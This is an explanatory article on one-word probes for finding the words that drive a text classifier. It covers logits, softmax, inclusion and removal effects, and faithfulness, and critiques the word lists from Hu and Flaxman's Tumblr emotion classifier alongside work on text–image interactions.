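# Ranking the words that drive a text classifier by testing it on one-word inputs

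## What a one-word probe measures

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or an emotion for a social media post. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Modern ones are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and inspecting those numbers rarely reveals why a text ended up in a particular category. A one-word probe is one simple way to look for the words that drive the result. It consists of running the trained model on a single word, keeping everything else in the input neutral, and recording the output. Repeating this over a vocabulary and sorting the outputs produces a list of top words for each category.

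The method requires only running the model, and the resulting list of words is easy to read. A developer might use the list to check that a classifier relies on sensible cues, or to find cues it should not rely on, such as the name of a religion in a filter for abusive comments. How well the list explains the model's behavior on longer texts depends on how the model combines words into a score.

### From text to probabilities

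Software first cuts the text into units called tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that new words keep turning up as a text grows, with its vocabulary rising a little faster than the square root of its length. Any fixed list of whole words therefore misses some, so language models mostly use subwords, smaller pieces that can be recombined into words the model has never processed. A single word typed by the researcher may therefore reach the model as two or three tokens, and a list of all the model's tokens will include fragments no reader would call words.

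Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions. Words with related meanings are close together in that space, so "dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "tree". Some classifiers average the vectors of a text. Others process them in order, so the same word can contribute differently depending on its neighbours.

At the end of the computation each category has a raw score, its logit. In logistic regression, the simplest case that Jurafsky and Martin treat, the logit is a weighted sum. The classifier multiplies each feature of the text (a count of some word, say) by a weight learned from the training examples, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

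z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the features are word counts, an empty text sets every x to zero and leaves only b. This is the class baseline, the score a category receives when the input contains no words. Neural networks also have class baselines, but they need not correspond to any single number inside the network.

Logits can take any value, including negative ones. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one, by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

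P(category i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the textbook's example, six categories with logits of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 receive probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The highest logit exceeds the next highest by two, and its category receives about three quarters of the probability.

A word's probability for "positive" depends on its logits for every category, because all the categories share one denominator. Ranking words by probability can therefore give a different order from ranking them by logit. In an illustrative three-way sentiment classifier from Jurafsky and Martin, an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral. With everything else at zero, an exclamation mark gets a probability of 60% for positive and 40% for negative. A word with a logit of 2 for positive and 0 for the other two categories gets 79% for positive,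 so it ranks above the exclamation mark by probability despite its lower logit. Raw logits also need care because adding the same constant to every category's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of a logit's size may not affect the model's answer.

### The procedure

A researcher who wants to rank words in this way goes through five steps.

1. Choose a vocabulary, such as the most frequent words in the training data or every token the model accepts.
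2. Fix the neutral input. For a model that reads only text, this may be an empty text. A model that also takes a picture needs a stand-in for the picture, such as an average image.
3. Run the model once on each word and record the logit or probability of every category.
4. Run the model on the neutral input alone and subtract the resulting class baselines, or skip this step and keep the raw scores.
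5. Sort the words separately for each category and keep the top of each list.

In *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis To Explore the Structure of Emotions*, Hu and Flaxman (2018) applied this procedure to a classifier of emotions in Tumblr posts. They did not mention a baseline.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the order of words within a category, because it shifts every word's score by the same amount. It does make the sign of each score meaningful. A category that is common in the training data may score highly even on an empty text, and without the subtraction every word would then appear to favour it. After the subtraction, a word's score is positive if the word raised the category's score and negative if it lowered it.

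One-word probes need little computation. Testing 1,000 words takes 1,000 runs of the classifier, plus one for the baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes more than two dozen explanation methods in a common notation, compares the computation needed by simple and more demanding methods. Adding or removing features one at a time takes one evaluation per feature. Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over all combinations of the other words, in principle require 2ⁿ evaluations for n words, or over a million for a text of twenty words.

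### Adding a word and deleting a word

Write f(text) for the model's score for one category. The baseline-corrected probe measures the inclusion effect of a word:

f(word) − f(empty)

Much of the research on explaining classifiers measures the removal effect instead, which starts from a real text:

f(text) − f(text without the word)

*Explaining by Removing* gives formulas for removing a single feature and for including a single feature, and describes one as essentially the reverse of the other. Five of the approaches it groups together remove a single feature, and only one, univariate predictors, includes a single feature. That approach trains a separate model for each feature and measures how well the model predicts the label. A one-word probe is a different experiment because it applies the same subtraction to a model trained on full texts.

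*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) defines a word's removal effect as the drop in the predicted label's probability when that word is left out. The technique is still in use. *AISA* (2026), a safety system for highway construction, deletes each word of an accident report in turn, rescores the shortened report, and highlights the words whose removal most reduces the probability of a given injury code.

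The two effects can differ widely. Suppose a review classifier has two categories and its logit for "negative" is 0 for every input.

| Text | Logit for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 50% |
| good | +2 | 88% |
| not | −0.5 | 38% |
| not good | −1.5 | 18% |

The inclusion effect of "good" is 2 − 0 = +2, which is the change in score when the word is added to an empty input. Its removal effect in "not good" is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1, which is the change when the word is added to "not". Both measurements are correct, although they have opposite signs.

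The difference comes from an interaction, which is the amount by which the joint effect of the two words differs from the sum of their separate effects. If the model were additive, "not good" would score 0 + 2 − 0.5 = +1.5. It scores −1.5, so the interaction is −3. For each word, the removal effect is also 3 lower than the inclusion effect: −1 instead of +2 for "good", and −3.5 instead of −0.5 for "not". In a longer text, the gap for a word is the sum of all the interactions that involve it. An additive model has no interactions, so the inclusion effect equals the removal effect for every word in every text.

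Negation is a common case. Jurafsky and Martin's example of a handwritten rule for classifying reviews counts "love" as positive unless "don't" comes before it. Hu and Flaxman cite "not entertained" as a phrase that depends on word order. Removal effects also vary with the surrounding text. Feng and colleagues measured them for a model that answers questions about a passage. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

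### What a list of top words can be evidence for

People draw claims of different strength from a ranking. The safest claims are about words in isolation, such as that the model produces a particular score given the text "good" and a particular neutral input. Such a claim is true by construction, and anyone who has the model can repeat the run.

The claim that the word pushes ordinary texts towards the category is stronger, and the example above shows that it can be false even when the researcher has made no mistake. To test it on ordinary texts, a researcher could, for instance, delete "good" from every review that contains it and average the changes in the classifier's output. The individual changes would show how often phrases like "not good" reverse the effect and how often "good" acts much as it does alone.

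Readers may also take the list as evidence about the people who wrote the training data (angry people use these words) or about language (these words mean anger). The model is indirect evidence for either. Counting words in the labelled texts would be a more direct way to learn about the data, and asking readers would be a more direct way to learn what the words mean. The two answers can differ. If most reviews that mention a certain director happen to be favourable, the director's surname becomes a shortcut word, one that predicts the label without being a good reason for it. The surname might then push ordinary reviews towards "positive" quite reliably, even though it doesn't mean anything positive.

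### One prediction or a whole model

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global explanations, which concern the entire model, and add an intermediate type that summarises the model with regard to one category. A removal effect is local because it is measured on the particular text from which the word was removed. A list of top words for "angry" fits the intermediate type, although each score in it is a local explanation of an artificial one-word text.

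*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes a global explanation as one that reveals how the model works independently of any particular input, and places only four of the papers it covers in that category. Every score in a one-word ranking depends on the same neutral input, so the ranking includes whatever that input contributes, even though it seems independent of any particular input because it uses no real text.

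### Faithful and plausible explanations

A word list may look right and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the standard terms for this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

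They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. This argument fits word lists well. A list for "happy" that begins with "joy" and "smile" will satisfy a reader whether or not the model relies on those words in real posts. A strange word near the top might be an artefact of the probe, but it might equally be an accurate result from a strange model.

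An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true about which words mattered. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

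Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness by proxy. Sun describes two common tests. One deletes the highlighted words to see whether the model loses confidence, and the other keeps only those words to see whether the prediction stays the same. A one-word probe resembles the second test with a single word kept. Sun warns that such edits may produce inputs unlike the model's training data and may remove useful context, and this warning applies to one-word probes too. Sun considers validating faithfulness an open problem.

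*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes a more practical standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Someone who had only the one-word scores from the table would add +2 and −0.5 and wrongly predict a positive result for "not good", but might do well on reviews without negation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree because a method may be good enough for some tasks or inputs and poor for others.

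### The assumptions behind a ranking

Applying one-word scores to ordinary texts requires four assumptions.

1. The neutral input has no effect on the order of the words, so a different blank text or average image would give the same lists.
2. Words act separately, each contributing the same amount whatever surrounds it, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption and decline to endorse.
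3. The model handles one-word texts as it handles longer ones, even if they are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in its training data.
4. The vocabulary contains the words that matter.

Even testing every word in a complete dictionary would not guarantee finding what the classifier relies on. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes an experiment on a dataset in which every text of one category contained the name "John" and every text of the other had a random word in its place. A classifier can learn this task with perfect accuracy, but the absence of a name marks the second category, so a method that scores the words present in a text has nothing to highlight there. A one-word probe would presumably do no better, because almost any word except "John" would point to that category, and small accidental differences among those words would determine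 the top ten.

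## Emotion words from a classifier of Tumblr posts

Hu and Flaxman built their classifier to infer what people were feeling when they posted on Tumblr, a blogging site where most posts combine a picture with some text. Most earlier work had only classified text as positive or negative. They then fed the classifier single words to see which went with each emotion. They published twenty words for each of fifteen emotions and described how they had prepared the training text, so readers can check their interpretation against the lists.

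### Posts that come with labels

Tumblr users can tag their posts, for example with "#happy". Psychologists usually measure emotion by asking people how they feel, and Hu and Flaxman treated the tags as a noisy form of such self-reports. They concede that people choose what to post partly for the impression it makes, so the tags reflect emotions as people perform them online.

They picked fifteen emotions that were common as tags and that appeared in one of two standard psychological inventories. Searching for these tags produced 1,009,534 posts from January 2011 to September 2017. They dropped every post in which fewer than half the words were English, which left 578,699, and then every post without a picture, which left 256,897. The categories were very unequal in size. The published percentages imply that about 55,000 of the remaining posts were tagged Happy and only about 1,600 Disgusted.

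If the tag word also appeared in the text of a post, the researchers deleted it so that the classifier couldn't identify the tag from it. This affects the word lists, because a post tagged Angry lost the word "angry" but kept "annoyed" or "sad" if the writer had used them.

### The classifier

The model has one part for pictures and one for text. For pictures, Hu and Flaxman took Inception, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and adjusted its last part. The adjusted network reduces each picture to 256 numbers. For text, they looked up each word in a published table of GloVe word vectors learned from Twitter. A recurrent network then processes the vectors in order, updating a running summary of 1,024 numbers after each word. It processes at most the first 50 words, which covers the whole text of about three quarters of the posts. A final layer computes fifteen logits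 from both sets of numbers, and these go through a softmax.

| Input | Accuracy on training posts | Accuracy on test posts |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 43% | 36% |
| Text only | 72% | 69% |
| Picture and text | 80% | 72% |

The researchers report that guessing at random in proportion to how common each emotion is would score 11%. Always answering "Happy" would score about 21% if the test posts had the same mix of tags. Text carries most of the information, and the picture adds three percentage points.

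Even that small gain may depend on details of the design. *OceanNet*, an undergraduate dissertation at the University of Manchester, describes a similar classifier trained on newly collected Tumblr posts. It reached 68% with text, 41% with pictures and 62% with both, so adding pictures made it worse than using text alone. This classifier joins the two networks directly to a softmax, without the extra layer in between.

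### The word lists

To probe the classifier, Hu and Flaxman made an artificial post from each of the 1,000 most frequent words in their dataset. Each post had the single word as its text and the mean image, made from the average value of each colour channel, as its picture. They ranked the words separately for each emotion, and printed the top ten in the main text and the next ten in an appendix. Seven of the fifteen top-ten lists are below.

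| Emotion | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| Happy | healthy, loving, enjoy, wonderful, warm, happiness, smile, lovely, cute, proud |
| Amazed | surprised, excited, amazing, woke, realized, awesome, happening, ashamed, yeah, happened |
| Scared | terrified, scary, panic, nervous, fear, afraid, horrible, woke, happening, worried |
| Angry | anger, fear, panic, annoying, hate, mad, upset, anxiety, scares, stupid |
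| Ashamed | totally, honestly, sorry, absolutely, freaking, honest, completely, stupid, seriously, am |
| Annoyed | pissed, ashamed, angry, nervous, speak, surprised, tired, worried, ignore, phone |
| Disgusted | ashamed, totally, angry, hate, stupid, annoyed, horrible, scares, freaking, absolutely |

The researchers inspected the lists and found no word out of place, except possibly "ashamed" under Amazed. They suggested that their method could replace the hand-made word lists that psychologists use, such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which sorts English words into categories like "Anxiety".

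Most of the words look sensible, and those for Happy and Scared resemble lists of synonyms. But inspecting the words only tests whether they are plausible, and it is a lenient test because a reader can usually think of a reason for a word, such as why "phone" might annoy people. "Towards" and "push", which are both in the top twenty for Calm, are harder to explain.

The lists also rank the words without giving their scores. "Totally" comes first under Ashamed, but the classifier might have given it a 60% or a 5% probability of Ashamed. Some word has to come first in every list, even if none of the 1,000 words points strongly to the emotion.

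### Label words under other emotions

The word "angry" is not among the top twenty words for Angry. Ten of the fifteen label words appear in the two tables, 21 times in all, but always under an emotion other than their own.

| Label word | Emotions that have it in their top twenty |
|---|---|
| surprised | Annoyed, Excited, Optimistic, Amazed |
| ashamed | Annoyed, Amazed, Disgusted |
| annoyed | Surprised, Ashamed, Disgusted |
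| angry | Annoyed, Disgusted |
| scared | Annoyed, Disgusted |
| sad | Ashamed, Pensive |
| calm | Optimistic, Pensive |
| happy | Excited |
| excited | Amazed |
| bored | Annoyed |

Hu and Flaxman do not discuss this pattern. The most likely cause is the deletion step. Suppose that 100 posts originally contained the word "angry", of which 60 had the tag Angry, 20 Annoyed, 10 Disgusted and 10 something else. Deleting "angry" from the 60 leaves 40 posts that contain it, half of them tagged Annoyed and none tagged Angry. A classifier that learned these proportions perfectly would give the one-word text "angry" a 50% probability of Annoyed and a 0% probability of Angry. The deletion was meant to remove a clue to the tag, but it made the presence of "angry" rule out the tag Angry.

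This explanation also fits where the displaced words landed. Hu and Flaxman grouped the emotions by how the classifier's probabilities for them rose and fell together across posts, and Angry, Ashamed, Annoyed and Disgusted formed one cluster. The words "angry", "ashamed" and "annoyed" appear eight times in the table above, six of them under another emotion in that cluster. People make similar associations. In *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013), paid online workers marked which emotions a word suggests, and words for anger tended to suggest disgust as well.

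The list for Ashamed may show another trace of the deletion. It consists largely of words like "totally", "absolutely" and "completely", and it ends with "am". Deleting "ashamed" from a sentence like "I am totally ashamed" would leave such words behind. But people who feel ashamed may also write more emphatically, and the lists alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence is inconclusive. If the ten label words had been placed in the lists at random, there would be about a one in five chance that none appeared under its own emotion. The pattern is surprising only because one would expect each word to be strongly associated with its own emotion. The results for related words are also inconsistent. "Anger" is first under Angry and "scary" is second under Scared, as one would expect if the program deleted only the exact tag. But "annoying", "scares" and "sadness",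 like the label words, appear only under other emotions. Removing the letters "sad" wherever they occurred would have damaged "sadness" too, but would not explain "annoying" or "scares".

Label words can also be missing from their own lists when the lists are made by a quite different method. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) derives a vector for each emotion inside a general language model and lists the five tokens whose output scores the vector raises most. "Proud" and "desperate" top the lists for Proud and Desperate, but the list for Angry contains "rage", "angrily" and three forms of "anger", without "angry" itself. The lists for Sad and Happy also lack their label words. These lists are only a quarter as long as the Tumblr ones, so the absences mean less, but they are a reason not to treat a missing label word as proof of deletion.

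Retraining the classifier on the original text would settle whether the deletion is responsible. If it is, "angry" should move to the top of its own list. A third classifier, trained after deleting all fifteen label words from every post, would have neither the original clue nor the reversed one. Hu and Flaxman could not redistribute the posts for licensing reasons, but they published the code for collecting them and repeating the analysis.

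### Irony as an explanation for "ashamed"

Hu and Flaxman attributed the appearance of "ashamed" under Amazed to people sometimes using the tag ironically. Sosea and Caragea (2025), in *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, give an example of irony in which a complaint uses "amazing" and "love" to convey anger about rules that change just before a deadline. Tags and words also disagree fairly often. Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, examined 231 social media posts that had an emotion hashtag and at least one strongly positive or negative word. In 26.8% of them, all the strong words had the opposite polarity to the hashtag. Irony would produce such posts, but so would negation or mixed feelings.

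The deletion accounts for the absence of "ashamed" from Ashamed and for the other nine label words, whereas irony would explain only one entry. But the deletion does not explain why "ashamed" appears under Amazed rather than Sad, which would seem more natural. Irony could be the reason, but so could chance, since only about 3,600 posts were tagged Amazed. Reading the posts with that tag that contain "ashamed" would be the obvious way to find out.

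The displaced words matter for the proposal to replace LIWC with these lists. A psychologist who counted words from the Tumblr lists would score "I am angry" as evidence of annoyance and disgust, and the word "angry" would not raise the anger score. The lists could therefore be a poor dictionary of emotion even if they describe the classifier accurately.

### What remains when the emotion word is gone

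The text-only classifier still reached 69% after the label word was deleted. *Proceedings of the 9th Workshop on Computational Approaches to Subjectivity* (2018) describes a competition held the same year that had a similar result. The organisers collected tweets that each contained an explicit emotion word, masked the word, and asked 30 teams to predict the emotion from the rest. The best team scored 71% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A baseline that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words scored 60%. The automatic systems appeared to do better than human annotators, possibly because they used subtle cues that people overlook. If so, some of the odd entries in the Tumblr lists might be real cues too.

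Hu and Flaxman also masked words differently from the competition, which masked a word in every tweet, whatever its emotion. They deleted a word from a Tumblr post only if it matched the post's tag, so the word's presence became informative.

Other recent studies reach different conclusions about how much classifiers depend on openly emotional words. Sosea and Caragea had students rewrite texts that a classifier based on the language model BERT had labelled correctly. The students removed explicit emotional cues while keeping the meaning and the emotion, and stopped when the classifier failed or after four attempts. In one example, changing "thank you" to "shout out to you" cut the classifier's confidence in "gratitude" from 0.99 to 0.21. On a set of Reddit comments, BERT's F1 fell from 0.59 on the original test set to 0.05 on the most heavily rewritten texts. The method caused part of that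 fall, because the students kept rewriting until BERT got the answer wrong. But ChatGPT's F1 also fell, from 0.63 to 0.17, even though ChatGPT was not used to choose the rewrites.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found a much smaller effect in comments from the same Reddit dataset. Barenholtz represented each comment by the plain average of its word vectors and used AUC to measure how well these averages separated each of 27 emotions from the rest. AUC is the probability that a comment with the emotion scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

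The two experiments are compatible. The students removed from each text whatever the classifier was relying on, whereas Barenholtz discarded some comments and left the others unedited, so they still contained the ordinary vocabulary that accompanies an emotion. Barenholtz's example is a story about desperation that never uses the word but describes an unemployed man who is facing arrest and whose wife has left him.

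A researcher who wants to study emotion without emotion words therefore has to do more than delete the label. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) is a set of test texts written without emotional keywords, which its developers checked against a published lexicon of about 14,000 words. The emotional texts contained slightly fewer of the lexicon's emotion words than the neutral ones, and the matches did not distinguish the eight target emotions. But this check covers only the words in the lexicon. In Barenholtz's tests on stories written under instructions not to name the emotion, averaging the word vectors was still enough to identify the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time.

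These leftover words may be the most informative part of the Tumblr lists. "Tears" under Sad and "birthday" under Surprised suggest situations in which people feel those emotions. Deleting the label word, which would otherwise have come first, may have made such words easier to see.

### Which sense of "woke"?

Hu and Flaxman singled out the word "woke", which is in the top ten for Scared and Amazed and in the top twenty for Calm. They read it in its political sense, alert to racial or social injustice, and presented it as a modern word that their method had found and that LIWC does not list among its emotion words.

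The other words in the lists suggest that "woke" is the past tense of "wake". "Asleep" is in the top twenty for both Scared and Amazed. Calm has "sleep" in its top ten and "morning" directly after "woke". Of the twelve emotions whose lists lack "woke", only Bored has either "sleep" or "asleep". Someone who woke from a nightmare might well tag the post Scared, and someone who woke to good news might choose Amazed.

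This evidence is circumstantial, because two words can be close together in a ranking without ever occurring in the same post, and the political sense was in use during the years the data covers. The probe cannot separate the two senses, because they have the same spelling and GloVe stores one vector per spelling. Barenholtz makes the same point with "sharp", which has a single vector for "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". In a real post, the recurrent network could use the other words to tell the senses apart. A one-word text has no other words, so the score reflects whatever mix of uses the vector and the classifier learned in training. Running the classifier on "woke up" and "stay woke" would have been an easy way to learn more.

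People have the same difficulty with isolated words. Öhman and Mohammad asked students to judge 50 English words as positive, negative, both or neither, first alone and later in two different sentences. The same person's judgement changed in 56.8% of the comparisons. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency, since judgements also changed in 19.9% of cases for control words, whose sentences were meant to preserve the usual reading. The rate was 66.9% for words whose sentences brought out different meanings, and 62.4% when the sentences changed only how the writer evaluated the thing described. Identifying the right sense of "woke" would therefore not be enough to predict its effect in a post.

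The students also had mixed feelings less often when they saw a word in context, choosing "both" for 8.9% of these words compared with 23.2% of the isolated words. The researchers had picked words likely to depend on context, so the rates for ordinary vocabulary are probably lower. Even so, a single score for a context-dependent word would misrepresent many of its uses, whether a person or a classifier assigned it.

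### Traces of time and place

Some entries reflect when and where the researchers collected the data more than they reflect emotion. For example, "2017" is eleventh under Excited, and a classifier trained on posts from a few years later would presumably have picked up a different year. The year may be there because people get excited about what is coming, since the same list contains "tonight", "tomorrow" and "hopefully". This explanation is simpler than one based on Tumblr's search limits, which kept posts with the most popular tags, such as Happy and Angry, from going as far back in time as the others. Those limits could have tied recent dates to the popular tags, but "2017" appears under neither Happy nor Angry.

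"Tumblr" and "facebook" are both in the top twenty words for Disgusted, perhaps because people were complaining about the sites. The category has only about 1,600 posts, so a few hundred complaints would be enough to create a strong association. "Yang", under Amazed, might come from "yin and yang" or from a name, but it is also a very common Indonesian word meaning "which" or "that". Hu and Flaxman used GloVe's vocabulary to decide which words were English, and they note that this vocabulary includes some foreign words, so a few Indonesian posts could have passed the filter.

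Testing only the 1,000 most frequent words in the whole dataset also favours the large categories, because Happy had about 35 times as many posts as Disgusted. A word that was typical of disgusted posts but rare elsewhere could easily be left out. "Disgusting" and "gross" are in none of the lists, and readers cannot tell whether the classifier gave them low scores or the researchers never tested them. The same uncertainty applies to the label words "disgusted", "amazed", "optimistic" and "pensive", which are also missing from the tables. The only other missing label word is "love", which was surely common enough to be tested. Choosing some words from each category would have made words typical of the rare emotions more likely to be tested.

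The list of tested words would have resolved much of this, especially if it included the number of posts containing each word. Readers could then have told whether a word scored badly or was absent, and whether a habit was widespread or limited to a few users.

### A check against rated photographs

Hu and Flaxman tested the classifier on one-word texts against human judgements, but in a different setting. They used OASIS, a set of 900 colour photographs that people had rated for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how stirring). Each photograph has a short class label, such as "Flowers" or "Alcohol". They gave the classifier each photograph with its label as the text.

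To compare the classifier's fifteen probabilities with two ratings, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the probabilities vary most. They had already found these directions in the Tumblr posts. The first explained 28.8% of the variation and seemed to separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

| Component | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
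|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 3% |
| Second | 17% | 22% |
| Third | 30% | 11% |

The correlation of 58% means the first component shares about a third of its variation with the human ratings of pleasantness (0.58² ≈ 0.34). This is evidence that the classifier can still give broadly sensible answers when the text is a single word and the picture comes from outside Tumblr.

This is weak evidence for the word lists, though. The photographs were real, so they may account for much of the agreement, and the researchers report no run with the labels alone. The test also concerns a broad contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, while the lists make finer distinctions, so a classifier could pass it and still confuse Angry with Annoyed. The weak correlations with arousal are a reason to be especially cautious about words that are supposed to separate a calm emotion from an agitated one of similar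 pleasantness.

### Conditions that stayed the same

The published lists come from one classifier, one filler picture (the mean image) and one kind of text. Hu and Flaxman do not report repeating the probe with another picture, so readers cannot tell how much the mean image affected the order. They also do not report lists from a second training run. Neural networks start from random values, so two runs on the same data can reach similar accuracy but score individual words differently. Scores for the rare emotions are most likely to differ, because the classifier has fewer posts to learn them from.

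They also did not test the words in longer texts. Inserting "surprised" into a few hundred real posts and recording the change in the probability of Annoyed would have shown whether the word's place in that list reflects its effect in ordinary posts. This test is especially relevant because the researchers chose a recurrent network so that a word's effect could depend on the words around it.

Researchers have since produced emotion word lists that draw on surrounding text. *SpanEmo* (2021), a classifier that can assign several emotions to one tweet, computes a vector for every word in a sentence and compares it with a vector for each emotion. Its developers ran it on every tweet in a validation set and reported the ten words closest to each emotion. Anger and disgust shared "pissed", "wrath" and "smashed", so the overlap between neighbouring emotions also appears when the words come from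 real sentences. To measure how a word affects the prediction, the researchers would still have to change the word and run the classifier again, because closeness between vectors does not measure that effect.

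## What a neutral image or blank text adds to the score

A classifier that takes both a picture and a text cannot run on a word alone, so the researcher has to supply a picture, as Hu and Flaxman did with their mean image. A different picture may change the word lists, depending on how the classifier combines its two inputs and whether the researcher sorts the words by logit or by probability.

### When the picture cannot change the order

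In the simplest case, the classifier computes one contribution from the text and another from the image and adds them. For a text t, an image v and a category i, the logit is then

zᵢ(t, v) = aᵢ(t) + cᵢ(v)

The image stays the same throughout a one-word probe, so cᵢ(v) is the same number for every word. Replacing a grey image with a photograph of a beach might raise every word's logit for Happy by 1.3, but it would not change the ranking of the words.

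Sorting by probability doesn't guarantee this, because the softmax also depends on what the image adds to the other categories. Suppose word U has text logits of (2, 2, 0) for categories A, B and C, and word V has (2, 0, 2).

| Image adds to (A, B, C) | Probability of A for U | Probability of A for V |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.42 | 0.26 |

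The words U and V tie on A if the image adds nothing. An image that favours B puts V ahead, because B was already a strong rival to A for U, and an image that favours C puts U ahead, even though neither image adds anything to A itself.

This cannot happen with only two categories, because the probability of A then depends only on the difference between the two logits, and an image with an additive effect shifts that difference by the same amount for every word. It can easily happen with fifteen emotions. Sorting by logit avoids the problem. Subtracting each word's average logit over all categories also removes the part of the logit that doesn't affect the model's answer.

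### Measuring interactions between text and image

Many classifiers are not additive. Hu and Flaxman's network has an extra layer that *OceanNet* lacks, and this layer can make a word's effect depend on the picture. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) measure how much a trained classifier benefits from such interactions. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), finds the additive model closest to the classifier.

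1. Take N posts, each with a text and an image, from the test data.
2. Run the classifier on every text with every image, including pairs that never occurred together. This takes N² runs.
3. Average the logits for each text over all the images, and for each image over all the texts. Also compute the average of all N² results.
4. Predict each original post's logits by adding its text average to its image average and subtracting the overall average.
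5. Compare the accuracy of these predictions with the classifier's own accuracy.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model has a smaller total squared error over the N² pairs. One equation in the paper adds the overall average instead of subtracting it, but the sign is correct in the algorithm and in the worked example, which has three texts, three images and a single logit.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
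|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

For text 2 with image 2, EMAP predicts 1.63 + 1.07 − 0.6 = 2.1. The classifier's logit is 3.0, so the interaction between that text and image is 0.9. Interactions can change the ranking of the texts. From highest logit to lowest, the order is 3, 2, 1 with image 1; 2, 1, 3 with image 2; and 2, 3, 1 with image 3. A researcher who probed with only one of these images could not tell that the others gave different rankings.

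Hessel and Lee first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy on tasks that need interactions. On an artificial task in which the label depended on the product of the two inputs, it lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. They also tested LXMERT, a network that processes text and images jointly, on two datasets of questions about pictures. EMAP lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on one and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other.

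The next seven tasks are based on social media posts. The table gives all measures in per cent for the best model that could use interactions.

| Task | Measure | Original | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an Instagram post | AUC | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Text–image relation on Instagram, semiotic | AUC | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Text–image relation on Instagram, contextual | AUC | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Text–image relation on Twitter | F1 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
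| More popular of two Reddit posts | Accuracy | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter sentiment, about 600 tweets | AUC | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter sentiment, about 4,000 tweets | Accuracy | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Only one task showed a clear loss after EMAP. On the larger sentiment dataset, by contrast, the best model kept nearly all of its almost five-point advantage over a purely linear one. EMAP removes interactions between text and image but keeps those within each, so "not" could still reverse the effect of "good". Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from interactions within the text or within the image.

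The two sentiment tasks are the closest to classifying emotions, and the results suggest that the choice of picture may matter little for such classifiers. The original and projected versions assigned the same label to over 95% of posts on every task except the Twitter relation task, but logits can change enough to reorder a list of words without changing the winning label. The posts were also real, whereas a one-word text with a grey rectangle is out of distribution, so the classifier could behave differently on it.

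### Memes whose label depends on the picture

Some tasks are designed so that neither the words nor the picture is enough alone. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents 10,000 memes labelled hateful or not. Its example is the caption "love the way you smell today", which is insulting over a picture of a skunk and harmless over a picture of roses. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make it harmless. These altered memes were added to the dataset and make up 40% of the test set. Another 40% are hateful memes that annotators could make harmless by replacing either the picture or the caption, and only 10% are hateful because of the text or the image alone.

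| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only, better of two | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Average of separate text and image scores | 63.2% |
| Best model that processes both jointly | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

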